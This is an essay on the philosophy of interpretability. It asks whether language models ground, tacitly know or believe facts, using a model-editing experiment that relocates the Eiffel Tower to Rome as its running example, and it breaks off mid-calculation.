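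Fodor and Lepore objected that an arrangement of points doesn't determine what the points represent. Three villages 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart would fit the table equally well. The researchers' labels made a point in each network stand for the Louvre. The objection shows that geometry isn't a complete theory of content, but the comparison can still be useful. If an informational or teleosemantic theory has already connected each point to a landmark, the distances can show how similarly two networks represent those landmarks.

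Comparing a network with a knowledge base is harder, since triples have no distances between them. One could instead compare roles by counting how many queries the two systems answer the same way. An edited model and an edited knowledge base would agree about which city the tower is in, agree less often about its country, and disagree when the query starts from Rome. Combining these results into one measure of similarity requires deciding how much each query matters, for instance whether a wrong answer about Italy counts for more than a wrong answer about iron. This means judging which inferences belong to the meaning of the fact, so the problem that holism raised for exact sameness also applies to similarity.

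## Are the model's states about the Eiffel Tower or only about words?

After the edit to GPT-J, some internal state leads the model to answer "Rome". There are at least three ways to read that state:

- *World reading.* It represents the tower as being in Rome.
- *Word reading.* It records that the name "Eiffel Tower" goes with the word "Rome".
- *Next-token reading.* It records that "Rome" is a likely next token.

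All three readings predict the same answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", but other prompts can separate them. One is "Is the Eiffel Tower in Italy?" The answer is yes or no, so a state that only made "Rome" more likely wouldn't change it. To separate the word reading from the world reading, a tester can describe a café in Oslo called the Eiffel Tower and then ask which city the café is in. A model that leans towards "Rome" is responding to the name. The tester can also refer to the tower by another name, for example by asking where *la dame de fer* stands.

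ROME edits do badly by this standard because they depend on the subject's own tokens. But this dependence is evidence about what the editing method adds to a model, and facts learned in ordinary training may be different.

Both readings can be true at once. Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it might serve by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. Similarly, a clerk who writes "Paris" on a form both writes the expected word and reports a location. So the question is whether the model's states are *only* about words or tokens.

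### Evidence against the narrower readings

The strict next-token reading fails for the vector at "Tower". The next token in the prompt is "is", yet Geva and colleagues found information in that vector that the model uses five tokens later. The vector can hold this information because training adjusts what the model computes at earlier positions to reduce errors on later tokens. The strict reading fits only the vector at "of", just before the answer.

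Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence that the model's states are about more than words. "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt about Dallas nor the answer, so the Texas features that affected the answer weren't copying a word in the prompt or predicting the next token. They could still be a link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin", so the experiment doesn't rule out that the states are only about words.

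Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the locations of places from Llama-2 models. This also counts against the next-token reading, since a position on the globe isn't a token. It rules out the simplest word reading too, in which the model has only a list of which names go together. But people tend to mention neighbouring places in the same texts, so a detailed enough record of how place names are used could contain a rough map.

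Pavlick describes a similar test with colours. The prompt paired colour names with positions in a colour space, covering the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then name distant colours such as navy much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Pavlick compares this to a person lost in the woods who, once shown north and east, can work out south and west. A tendency for "navy" to follow certain phrases wouldn't be enough, because the task also requires information about how navy relates to the other colours. However, web pages often list colour names with their numerical codes, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

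Pavlick's group also connected image networks to a language model trained only on text. A linear map turned the vector for each picture into an input for the language model, which then wrote a caption. Even with one image network that had learned without any words, the captions were roughly right, with errors such as mistaking a tennis racket for a baseball bat. A linear map can stretch or rotate an arrangement of points but can't reorganise it freely, so the language model's vectors must already have been arranged somewhat like the pictures' vectors. This is evidence against the version of the words-only view that says the links between words have nothing to do with what things look like. It doesn't show that the language model's vectors were about rackets before anyone fitted the map, since different things can share a structure.

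Comparisons across languages and formats most directly test whether the model's states are only about words. The tower's English and Chinese names have no characters in common, so an internal feature that responds to both, and affects the answer in the same way, can't be about the English name alone. If the feature also responds to a drawing of the tower made from slashes and dashes, or to code that draws it, then it isn't tied to names at all. Such evidence is more persuasive when the inputs have less in common. The edits in RippleEdits usually carried over to other names, but "La Tour Eiffel" still contains "Eiffel". Pavlick cites entries in an MLP layer that responded to periods of time written in different ways, such as "between 15.00 and 19.00" and "19.00 pm Friday until". These results are evidence against a state tied to one exact string, but the state could still stand for a family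 of interchangeable expressions.

With enough text, a system might learn every pattern in how people use words, including translations, maps and colour codes. It would then pass all these tests, but we could still ask whether any of its states were about the Eiffel Tower.

### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked this question about symbolic AI in 1990. Such a system manipulates symbols only by their shapes, and his symbol grounding problem is to explain how those symbols can refer to things in the world without relying on an outside interpreter. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings, so the learner never finds out what the words refer to.

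The small knowledge base has the same problem. Looking up the Eiffel Tower leads to Paris, looking up Paris leads to France, and looking up France leads back to Paris. In Harnad's terms, the triples have extrinsic meaning, which depends on interpreters, rather than intrinsic meaning, which would remain without them. Triples therefore can't serve as the standard for judging whether a neural network's representations are grounded.

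Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, such as a stored image of an object and the features that distinguish it from other objects. He expected neural networks to supply these representations and a symbolic system to be built on top of them. Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another. If the symbol Eiffel-Tower gets its meaning from an inner picture of the tower, something still has to make that picture about the tower.

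For language models, the question of what connects internal states to things in the world is called the vector grounding problem. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols of a symbolic AI program, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But this similarity is a relation between vectors, so it doesn't by itself connect any of them to iron or to Paris.

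### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that language models lack a connection to the things words refer to. In their 2020 thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through a telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, though it knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about. Then it cuts the cable and answers messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but intuitively the octopus doesn't mean anything by a word such as "coconut".

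Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for instance when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Mollo and Millière point out that current language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they use a version in which the people may never notice the change. This version is harder to test because it doesn't predict any failure, and it depends entirely on the intuition that learning patterns in signals isn't enough for meaning.

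Bender and Koller also supported the intuition by defining meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which a text alone doesn't contain. Pavlick replies that many linguists and cognitive scientists explain meaning by the role of symbols in thought. For example, someone who invents a notation to work out a problem can mean something by each symbol without intending to show it to anyone.

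*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* gives another argument for the importance of intentions. The same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intention determines which. If a visitor to Texas says "We saw the Eiffel Tower in Paris", her intention determines which tower and which Paris she means. According to this argument, language models have no such intentions, so nothing determines what their words mean. This is a serious objection to treating a model's sentences as assertions. It is less decisive for internal states, because thoughts presumably don't get their meaning from a further intention to communicate. Context may also help determine what a word refers to, since a transformer computes a different vector for "Paris" in a text about Texas.

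Even if meaning requires a connection to the world, the connection can be indirect. Pavlick gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Almost none of her readers have met Jean, but they can refer to her because the name reached them through someone who knew her. A language model that has read about the Eiffel Tower may likewise be connected to it by a chain that leads back to people who have seen it. Pavlick also cites evidence that children blind from birth develop language largely as sighted children do. But these children can touch, hear and move around, so the evidence doesn't show that a system could be connected to the world entirely through other people's words.

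### Five kinds of grounding

Mollo and Millière's argument that language models can be grounded has changed since their first version of 2023, and they published the final version in February 2026. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding. For the name "Eiffel Tower", these would be:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the name to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The tower itself |
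| Sensorimotor | Inner representations of seeing or climbing it |
| Relational | Other words, such as "Paris" and "iron" |
| Communicative | What two speakers have agreed to talk about |
| Epistemic | Entries about it in a knowledge base |

Only referential grounding connects the name "Eiffel Tower" to the tower itself. The other kinds of grounding connect the name to more representations, whose meaning also needs explaining. For example, linking a language model to a knowledge base gives it epistemic grounding, but an entry such as in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) is itself subject to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

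They then take two conditions for referential grounding from informational and teleosemantic theories. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for doing so.

The information condition is the easier one to meet. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so its patterns partly reflect how things are. Mollo and Millière compare language models with people who have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. In their 2026 summary, they acknowledge that language models differ substantially from people because the models rely on such reports for everything.

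### What training selects for

The selection condition is harder to meet, because predicting text seems to give a model's states the function of tracking words. Mollo and Millière's main answer is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers only by how true they are. The judges prefer an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris to one that puts it in Rome, and training makes that kind of answer more probable. The internal states that produce it persist because they carry the right information about the world, so they acquire the function of carrying it.

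Suppose, similarly, that the islanders in the octopus story try out the octopus's advice about coconuts and reward or punish it depending on whether the advice works, and that the octopus changes its replies accordingly. Its signals then depend on whether its earlier advice worked as well as on patterns in earlier messages, even though it has never seen a coconut.

GPT-J, the model that Meng and colleagues edited to place the tower in Rome, had no preference tuning. For that model, Mollo and Millière would have to rely on their more tentative argument that text prediction alone can be enough to make a model's states about the world. The same situation can be described in many ways. A model could memorise thousands of sentences that place the tower in Paris, or it could encode the location once and use it to predict all of them. The second method takes fewer parameters, so training should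 favour states that track the situations the text describes. Othello-GPT seems to have developed such states when it learned to track the board from lists of moves.

Mollo and Millière claim this only for limited domains. Othello is an especially favourable one because the position on the board strictly determines which moves are legal, while no comparably strict rule determines what people write about towers. The reversal curse also suggests that training doesn't always produce the most compact solution, since a model that encoded each fact only once should be able to use it in both directions. The case that a model's states are about the world is therefore weaker for GPT-J than for a chatbot whose developers trained it to give true answers.

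Adding images to training wouldn't automatically help. CLIP connects words to images by learning to match pictures with captions, but its training may not select for anything beyond correct matches. Attaching a language model to a robot's body doesn't help either if a separate program controls the movements. Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent models that learn from images, instructions and movements together, because training selects some of their internal states for helping the robot change its surroundings as intended.

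### Objections to grounding by training

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that preference tuning should determine whether a model's states have meaning, since it is a fairly minor adjustment and isn't what makes language models impressive. Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. Simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any. This answers the objection as Grindrod states it, but it is still strange that the vector at "Tower" could be almost the same before and after tuning, yet be about the tower's location only afterwards.

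Mollo and Millière accept that if a new network's random weights happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly, the new network's states would mean nothing, because no training had selected them. On their theory, a little further training would start to give those states functions. If so, researchers could not tell from any experiment on the two networks which one had states about the Eiffel Tower. They would also need to know how each network came about.

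Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to comparing training with evolution. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so a detector's survival depends on whether it responds to flies. A language model is instead shaped by human raters' judgments, and Cojocariu concludes that its connection to the world derives from theirs. This is a good point about what raters reward, since a rater who has never visited Paris checks the answer against memory or another text, and would reward a false answer that everyone believed. The model's states might then have the function of tracking what raters believe. Raters' beliefs about the tower's location nearly always match its actual location, so training gives little basis for deciding which of the two the states track.

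But borrowing doesn't obviously remove meaning, since most people also borrow their connection to uranium from others. Cojocariu argues more fundamentally that grounding starts in an organism's own encounters with the world. When a child learns the word "cat", she has already seen and stroked cats, and the word attaches to that experience. He infers that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from sufficiently good mastery of language. By this standard neither the language model nor the knowledge base is grounded, so the objection is no reason to prefer the triple.

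Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Mollo and Millière's summary, asks how a language model differs from an automatic controller, such as one that regulates temperature. As with a language model, people tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour. Mollo and Millière could accept that some of the controller's states are about temperature, because they don't claim that having such states amounts to understanding, knowledge or a mind. Their standard is low, and a language model that met it would have states about the world in the way that a simple animal does.

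Even if a model's states are about the world, they need not have the content of in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that these states track features of the world that don't line up with human concepts, because a model's training and conditions for success are so unlike ours. For instance, one state might track everything a visitor to Paris is likely to photograph. That state would be about the world, including the tower, but would not separately represent where the tower stands.

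## Is the fact explicitly represented, tacitly known, or neither?

A language model might answer "Paris" every time it is asked where the Eiffel Tower is, even if it has no state that represents the tower's location. The answer could result from how the model works, just as a marble always settles at the bottom of a bowl that contains no record of where the bottom is.

Philosophers distinguish three grades, from strongest to weakest. A system *explicitly represents* a fact if it contains an expression that states it, as the small knowledge base does with in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris). It has *tacit knowledge* of the fact if it contains no such expression, but all its behaviour that agrees with the fact has a single internal cause. It merely *conforms* to the fact if its behaviour agrees with it, whatever the reason.

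In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a designer of chess software who said that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because it let opponents plan to chase the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit emerged from everything else the program did.

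Dennett's story leaves open whether the program had tacit knowledge of the rule or merely conformed to it. The program would have tacit knowledge if a common cause, such as a large bonus for pieces that attack many squares, drew its queen out in every opening, but it would only conform to the rule if a different quirk did so in each opening. Dennett used "tacit" more loosely, for any know-how that a system has without expressing it, so some disputes over whether models represent facts tacitly may only be about the meaning of the word.

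Dennett also argued that no system can explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess program may look up a rule about how knights move, but something has to apply the rule. If applying a rule always took another explicit rule, the program would never make a move. Similarly, the small knowledge base contains a rule about places inside other places, but no instructions for matching in(x, y) with in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris). It also has no line that puts the tower in France until the program derives one. Dennett called facts like this implicit, because they follow from what the system states explicitly.

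### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions for tacit knowledge in 1990, partly to answer W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Quine asked what could make one set of rules the speaker's own when several sets fit everything the speaker says. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a similar example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats, but may conform equally well to the rule that animals with slit pupils are.

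Davies's answer was to look at the causes of the behaviour. Budding explains his three conditions with an imaginary network that reads prompts about tourist sights and answers "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must stand for something. Here they are words about landmarks and cities.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them. A single mechanism would lead from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
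- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that share a meaning must also share a physical property that engages the mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever the prompt concerns the tower.

Interventions can reveal whether there is a common mechanism. Suppose three systems all give the right answer to the same three questions about the tower's location:

| System | What leads to "Paris" | Effect of altering one such part |
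|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | One line that a person can read | All three answers change |
| Network with tacit knowledge | One mechanism that all three questions engage | All three answers change |
| Network that memorised its answers | A separate route for each question | One answer changes |

The test identifies a network that memorised its answers, but it doesn't distinguish tacit knowledge from an explicit representation. Budding offers two criteria for that distinction. The practical one counts knowledge as tacit if people need special tools and a lot of interpretation to find it. The stricter one counts it as tacit only if nobody could describe the mechanism in meaningful terms, even in principle. If researchers one day fully describe the mechanism that produces the answer "Paris", the model's knowledge would be tacit by the practical criterion but explicit by the stricter one.

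Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the condition on syntactic structure. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee everywhere, but a network's pattern of activity for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism.

Budding replies that this condition is too strict for language models. Her weaker version is met if a model gives similar inputs nearby vectors, because the model will then tend to process them similarly. Her evidence for causal systematicity is the ROME edit, which changes the answer to paraphrases of the edited prompt while mostly leaving other facts unchanged. She concludes that some language models probably have tacit knowledge of facts, but calls the evidence preliminary.

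### Does the evidence support tacit knowledge?

Closeness between vectors is a poor substitute for a shared property. The vectors for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are probably close together too, but after an edit that changes only the tower's location, the model has to treat them differently. Davies's condition explains why all the prompts about the tower, and no others, engage one mechanism. Similarity comes in degrees, so it doesn't separate those prompts from the rest.

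Budding may not need the weaker condition for the simplest prompts. In GPT-family models, all prompts that begin "The Eiffel Tower" have the same vector at "Tower" at any given layer, whatever words follow. This is the strict kind of shared property Davies wanted, but it depends on the name rather than on what the name refers to. A prompt about a café called the Eiffel Tower can have it, while a prompt that calls the tower *la dame de fer* doesn't.

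The ROME evidence has a different weakness, which is that an edit can override an answer regardless of what produced it. If one edit changes the answer to many paraphrases of a question, this shows that they are all processed through the edited layer, but not that the original "Paris" answers had a common cause. Budding recognises part of this problem and notes that the mechanism may extend over several layers. It would be better evidence if disabling part of an unedited model stopped the model from answering "Paris" to any question about the Eiffel Tower's location, but left it able to say where the Louvre is.

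Davies's definition applies to one pattern of inputs and outputs at a time, which allows a more exact verdict. For prompts that name the tower and ask for its city, there is fair evidence of a common cause, since blocking attention to the subject's name greatly reduces the probability of the right answer. But edits often fail to carry over to descriptions such as "the tower named after Gustave Eiffel", and questions that start from the city seem to need a separate association. So the older models in these experiments may tacitly know how to get from the tower's name to its city, which is only part of what the triple expresses.

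Whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge is also controversial. People use a belief for many purposes, but they use tacit knowledge of grammar for little besides forming and understanding sentences, and they may lack the concepts needed to state the rules. Budding sets this dispute aside and keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because other researchers use it. A fact that a transformer can retrieve only in certain layers seems more like tacit knowledge of grammar than like a belief.

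### Facts as links between features

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest what a tacitly known fact might look like in the weights. Their account starts from features, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to things or properties. Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

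In the simplest MLP layer, one neuron would represent the Golden Gate Bridge, another would represent being in San Francisco, and a large weight between them would encode the fact that the bridge is there. But features rarely correspond to single neurons in real models. Instead, a whole matrix maps the bridge's direction to a weighted sum of other directions, for example 0.9 times "San Francisco", 1.0 times "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times "designed by Joseph Strauss". Beckmann and Queloz call a model's grasp of such connections "state-of-the-world understanding", which they rank above having concepts and below grasping a principle that unifies many facts.

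Even the single weight in the simple version would differ from a line in a knowledge base. Like a line, it would hold one fact separately and an operator could delete it, but it would only lead the model from the bridge to San Francisco. A program can match the line in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) with a rule, look it up by either the tower or the city, or check whether it contradicts another line. No part of the network searches the weight or compares it with others. In this respect the weight is more like a step a program performs than a statement it contains, which fits the difficulty models have with reversing facts.

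Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that a fact can be recovered from a system that doesn't represent it. A climate model can produce jet streams without a variable for them, and a suitable classifier could find them in its output, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer with Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves, whose record of the board is simple to read and affects its predictions. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie next to each other, roughly reproducing the board's grid, though they haven't shown that the model uses this layout. This is a good answer for the state of the board, which the model computes afresh in its activations. It helps less with facts stored in the weights, where researchers have found nothing as orderly as the grid.

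*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 ICLR blog post, rejects the idea that models store facts: "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." On this view, a model names Rome as Italy's capital because its activations follow a path that reliably ends in a region associated with Rome, not because it retrieves anything. Forgetting is then a kind of suppression, because an edit usually blocks only some of the paths to the old answer.

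The point about forgetting fits the evidence that ROME outweighs the old answer without finding and removing it. But a fact can be both stored and enacted. The cylinder of a music box has no musical notation on it, and the tune sounds only while the cylinder turns. We still say that the cylinder stores the tune, because its pins stay in place and moving them changes what the box plays. A model's weights likewise persist between prompts. The word "enacted" also doesn't settle which grade a fact belongs to, since a model can enact a fact through one shared mechanism or through many memorised sentences.

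Beckmann and Queloz stress that a language model uses crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side. A model might complete a famous sentence about the Eiffel Tower by reciting it and answer an unfamiliar question through a link between features. Whether the fact is explicitly represented, tacitly known, or neither would then depend on the prompt.

### Can a model have one belief at a time?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon set a more demanding standard in 1990. They argued that everyday explanations of behaviour assume *propositional modularity*, which means that beliefs are discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. Beliefs are discrete if a person can gain or lose one while keeping nearly all the others. They are semantically interpretable if it makes sense to group people by what they believe. They are causally active if one belief can lead to an action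 while another plays no part. For example, a tourist may believe that both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in Paris, but take the train there only because of the belief about the tower.

To show how this could be violated, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 simple statements were true, such as that dogs have fur. They trained another on the same statements plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra statement. Since the same weights contributed to every answer, there was also no way to tell which stored statement had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as ordinarily understood.

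Ramsey and colleagues rejected the idea that beliefs are in the activations, where separate patterns are easier to find, because a belief lasts while its owner thinks about other things and a pattern of activity doesn't.

Language models meet this standard only in part. ROME can add a single association to GPT-2 XL with little effect on neighbouring landmarks, which suggests that facts are stored separately. But the RippleEdits tests showed that such edits often damage other facts about the same subject. The best evidence that stored facts act as separate causes comes from the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lets us say that the Texas features, among others, led to "Austin". But those features are temporary activations, and Ramsey and colleagues required lasting states. The weights of current models still look much like those of the small network that Ramsey and colleagues used.

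This shows another difference from the knowledge base, where each line is discrete and human-readable, and the program can list the lines it used to reach a conclusion. It doesn't show that people have beliefs and language models don't. Ramsey and colleagues were arguing about people, and the brain may fail the same test.

### Propositions or loose concepts?

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is true. This takes more than finding the concepts in a model, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to find the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that represents the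 Eiffel Tower as being in Rome might take this to be true, or might only be supposing it because the prompt began with "Imagine that".

Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought logger", a second system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Dennett's program would be hard to log because the logger might find no single state that corresponds to "Get the queen out early", even though that entry would be useful to an opponent.

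The log would also have to deal with attitudes that aren't active. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. Philosophers call such beliefs dispositional, and they call a judgement that someone is making now occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network holds dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. A complete list of dispositional attitudes could be endless, since anyone who believes the tower is in Paris arguably also believes it is in Paris or on the moon, and so on for any alternative. He therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

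On this division, the edited GPT-J would have a dispositional belief that the tower is in Rome. Chalmers is cautious about such cases because the results of causal tracing and editing depend on the wording and direction of the prompt. These methods also handle only one fact at a time, which the researcher must choose in advance. He finds propositional probes more promising because they read facts such as works-as(Greg, nurse) from a model's activations.

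In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov objects that even these probes may find only separate concepts, not propositions. A model's activations can contain enough information to decide whether a proposition is true without containing the proposition. In one experiment that Chalmers cites, probes could tell whether a chest in a simple fictional world contained a key. The model might have represented the chest and the key separately, with some learned association between them, and the probe might have combined them. Changing the model's activations wouldn't settle whether the model represented the proposition, because disturbing either concept would also change the answer.

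Tsvetkov distinguishes associative binding, in which two vectors carry the same tag, from structural binding, in which the model joins the vectors into one representation. Propositional probes rely on tags, so she thinks they show only associative binding.

This requirement seems too strict. If a database kept "Eiffel-Tower" in one table and "Paris" in another, and linked them by giving both the record number 17, we would still say it stored the tower's location, even though it hadn't merged the two entries. A more serious gap, which Tsvetkov mentions only in a footnote, is that the tagged vectors have no component for the relation. A shared tag on "Greg" and "Italy" doesn't show whether Greg lives there or was born there. The tensor products that McCoy and colleagues fitted come closer to structural binding, but that evidence also concerns facts in the prompt, so it doesn't resolve Tsvetkov's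 doubt about facts in the weights.

Many directions in a model's activation space have one meaning that people can understand, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but this doesn't show that the model represents nothing else. A complete enough catalogue of the concepts that interpretability methods find might describe everything a model knows, an idea sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis holds that everything a model represents is a direction of this kind.

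One argument against the hypothesis adapts Dennett's point about rules. A feature that responds to Arabic text indicates that the text is Arabic, but doesn't explain how the model identified it. If every step needed its own feature, the explanation would never end, so some of the model's knowledge must lie in how it uses features. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step.

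A longer list of features can hide a model's structure. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A method that looks for more directions might list nine, one for each coloured shape, and the list wouldn't show that the model combines colours with shapes. A feature labelled "Eiffel Tower in Paris" could similarly hide the parts that the model combines. If a search found no such feature, the model might still have tacit knowledge of the fact, through the weights that lead from one feature to another.

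### Does the model mark the fact as true?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses that mark to decide what to write. A model could do this whether or not it has separate parts for the tower and the city. The small knowledge base doesn't need such a mark, because the program treats every line in the file as true. A language model also has to process fiction, lies and mistakes, so representing a sentence can't be the same as accepting it.

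Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a mark, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* The mark should usually be right about things the model ought to know. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. One probe scored over 80% on common facts, but once the researchers added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.
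- *Coherence.* The mark should respect logic and survive rewording. If the model marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. But "most Westerners believe this" could be nearly as coherent a property as truth, so a coherent mark might stand for that instead.
- *Uniformity.* The same mark should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. There is some weak evidence against this, since one study found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negative.
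- *Use.* The model should rely on the mark. Suppose researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the mark.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model could track the truth differently for every subject, but people would then have no general method for finding out what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets the four standards. They think it would then be much less useful to say that models have beliefs.

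A false claim such as the tower's move to Rome can't pass the test of accuracy by itself, so researchers first have to find a mark that works on ordinary facts and then check how the model marks the false claim. Slocum and colleagues did something similar with claims they taught a model through thousands of documents, and their standard probes gave some evidence that the model had come to believe those claims.

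ROME edits would probably have more trouble with coherence. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome contains the Eiffel Tower" describe the same situation, so a coherent model would mark both true or both false. ROME often fails to change a model's answers when the statement is reversed, and probing both sentences could help explain why. If the edited model marked both true, it would have a coherent belief that it failed to use when asked about Rome. If it marked only the edited sentence true, the edit would have changed how the model treats one wording without giving it a belief about where the tower is.

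## How can a claimed match be tested?

Suppose a researcher publishes a table that pairs states of a language model with triples, so that one pattern of activity counts as in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) and another as in(Colosseum, Rome). Pavlick treats the match between networks and symbols as an empirical question, so some possible result should be able to show the table is wrong. However, such tables can be very easy to produce.

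### A rock that looks up facts

Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a program. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that a system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states and follow one another in the right order. In 1988 he argued that this condition is trivial, because almost any physical object meets it for almost any program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, using the example of a wall that would count as running a word processor.

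For example, when a user asks the small knowledge base where the Eiffel Tower is, the program receives the query, matches a stored line and returns Paris. A rock warming in the sun also passes through three slightly different states at noon, one second later and two seconds later. If we label those states "query", "match" and "Paris", the rock counts as having looked up the tower's location, but we could equally have labelled the last state "Rome".

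David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold in situations that didn't occur. If the user had asked about the Colosseum, the program would have returned Rome, but there is no reason to think the rock would have gone into a state labelled "Rome". Chalmers also required a program's state to have several components, such as one for the query and one for the answer. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do.

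A table that only pairs recorded activations with triples is no better evidence of a match than the labels on the rock. The table must also predict what the model would do after changes that weren't used to build the table.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn Chalmers's idea into an exact condition. They describe both the program and the network as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing some variables from others. The program $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $L$ if this equation holds for every intervention $i$ that the mapping covers:

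$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L_i$ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states into the program's states, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. So changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the program.

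The usual intervention is an *interchange intervention*, in which researchers run the network on two prompts and insert part of its internal state from one run into the other. The inserted value is therefore one the network produces, which an arbitrary number might not be.

### The Colosseum's location in the Eiffel Tower's run

A symbolic model might have a single variable for a landmark's location. Separate rules read this variable to give the city, the country and the local language. The variable holds Paris in a run on the Eiffel Tower and Rome in a run on the Colosseum. If we insert the value from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, the symbolic model answers Rome, Italy and Italian.

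To test a language model, we first need a candidate for this variable, such as some part of the vector at "Tower" in a middle layer. We run the model on "The Colosseum is a famous landmark" and save the corresponding part of the vector at the end of "Colosseum". Then we run it on questions about the Eiffel Tower, overwrite the candidate part with the saved one each time, and let the later layers finish. The possible results include these:

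| Question about the Eiffel Tower | No intervention | One location feeds all three answers | The inserted part affects only the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| Country | France | Italy | France |
| Local language | French | Italian | French |
| Main material | iron | iron | iron |

The last row is a control. Copying the whole vector would also change the first three answers, but only because the model would then be answering questions about the Colosseum. For the last row, it would probably output "stone".

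Neither pattern is conclusive by itself. The three answers could change together because the inserted part contains three separate associations, so we should also look for a smaller part that changes only the city. If only the city changes, the model may have computed the country in an earlier layer. A symbolic program that had already saved France as the country would also keep it after someone changed the location. We would have to repeat the test at earlier layers before ruling out that the three answers depend on one stored location.

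It can also be hard to find the right part of the model, since it may be a direction rather than a set of neurons. Suppose the vector at the end of the name has only two numbers, (2, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (3, 4) for the Colosseum, and the model stores location along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and material along (0.8, −0.6). The tower's location is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and its material is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. The same sums give 5 and 0 for the Colosseum.

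To change only the location, we need a vector with location 5 and material 1:

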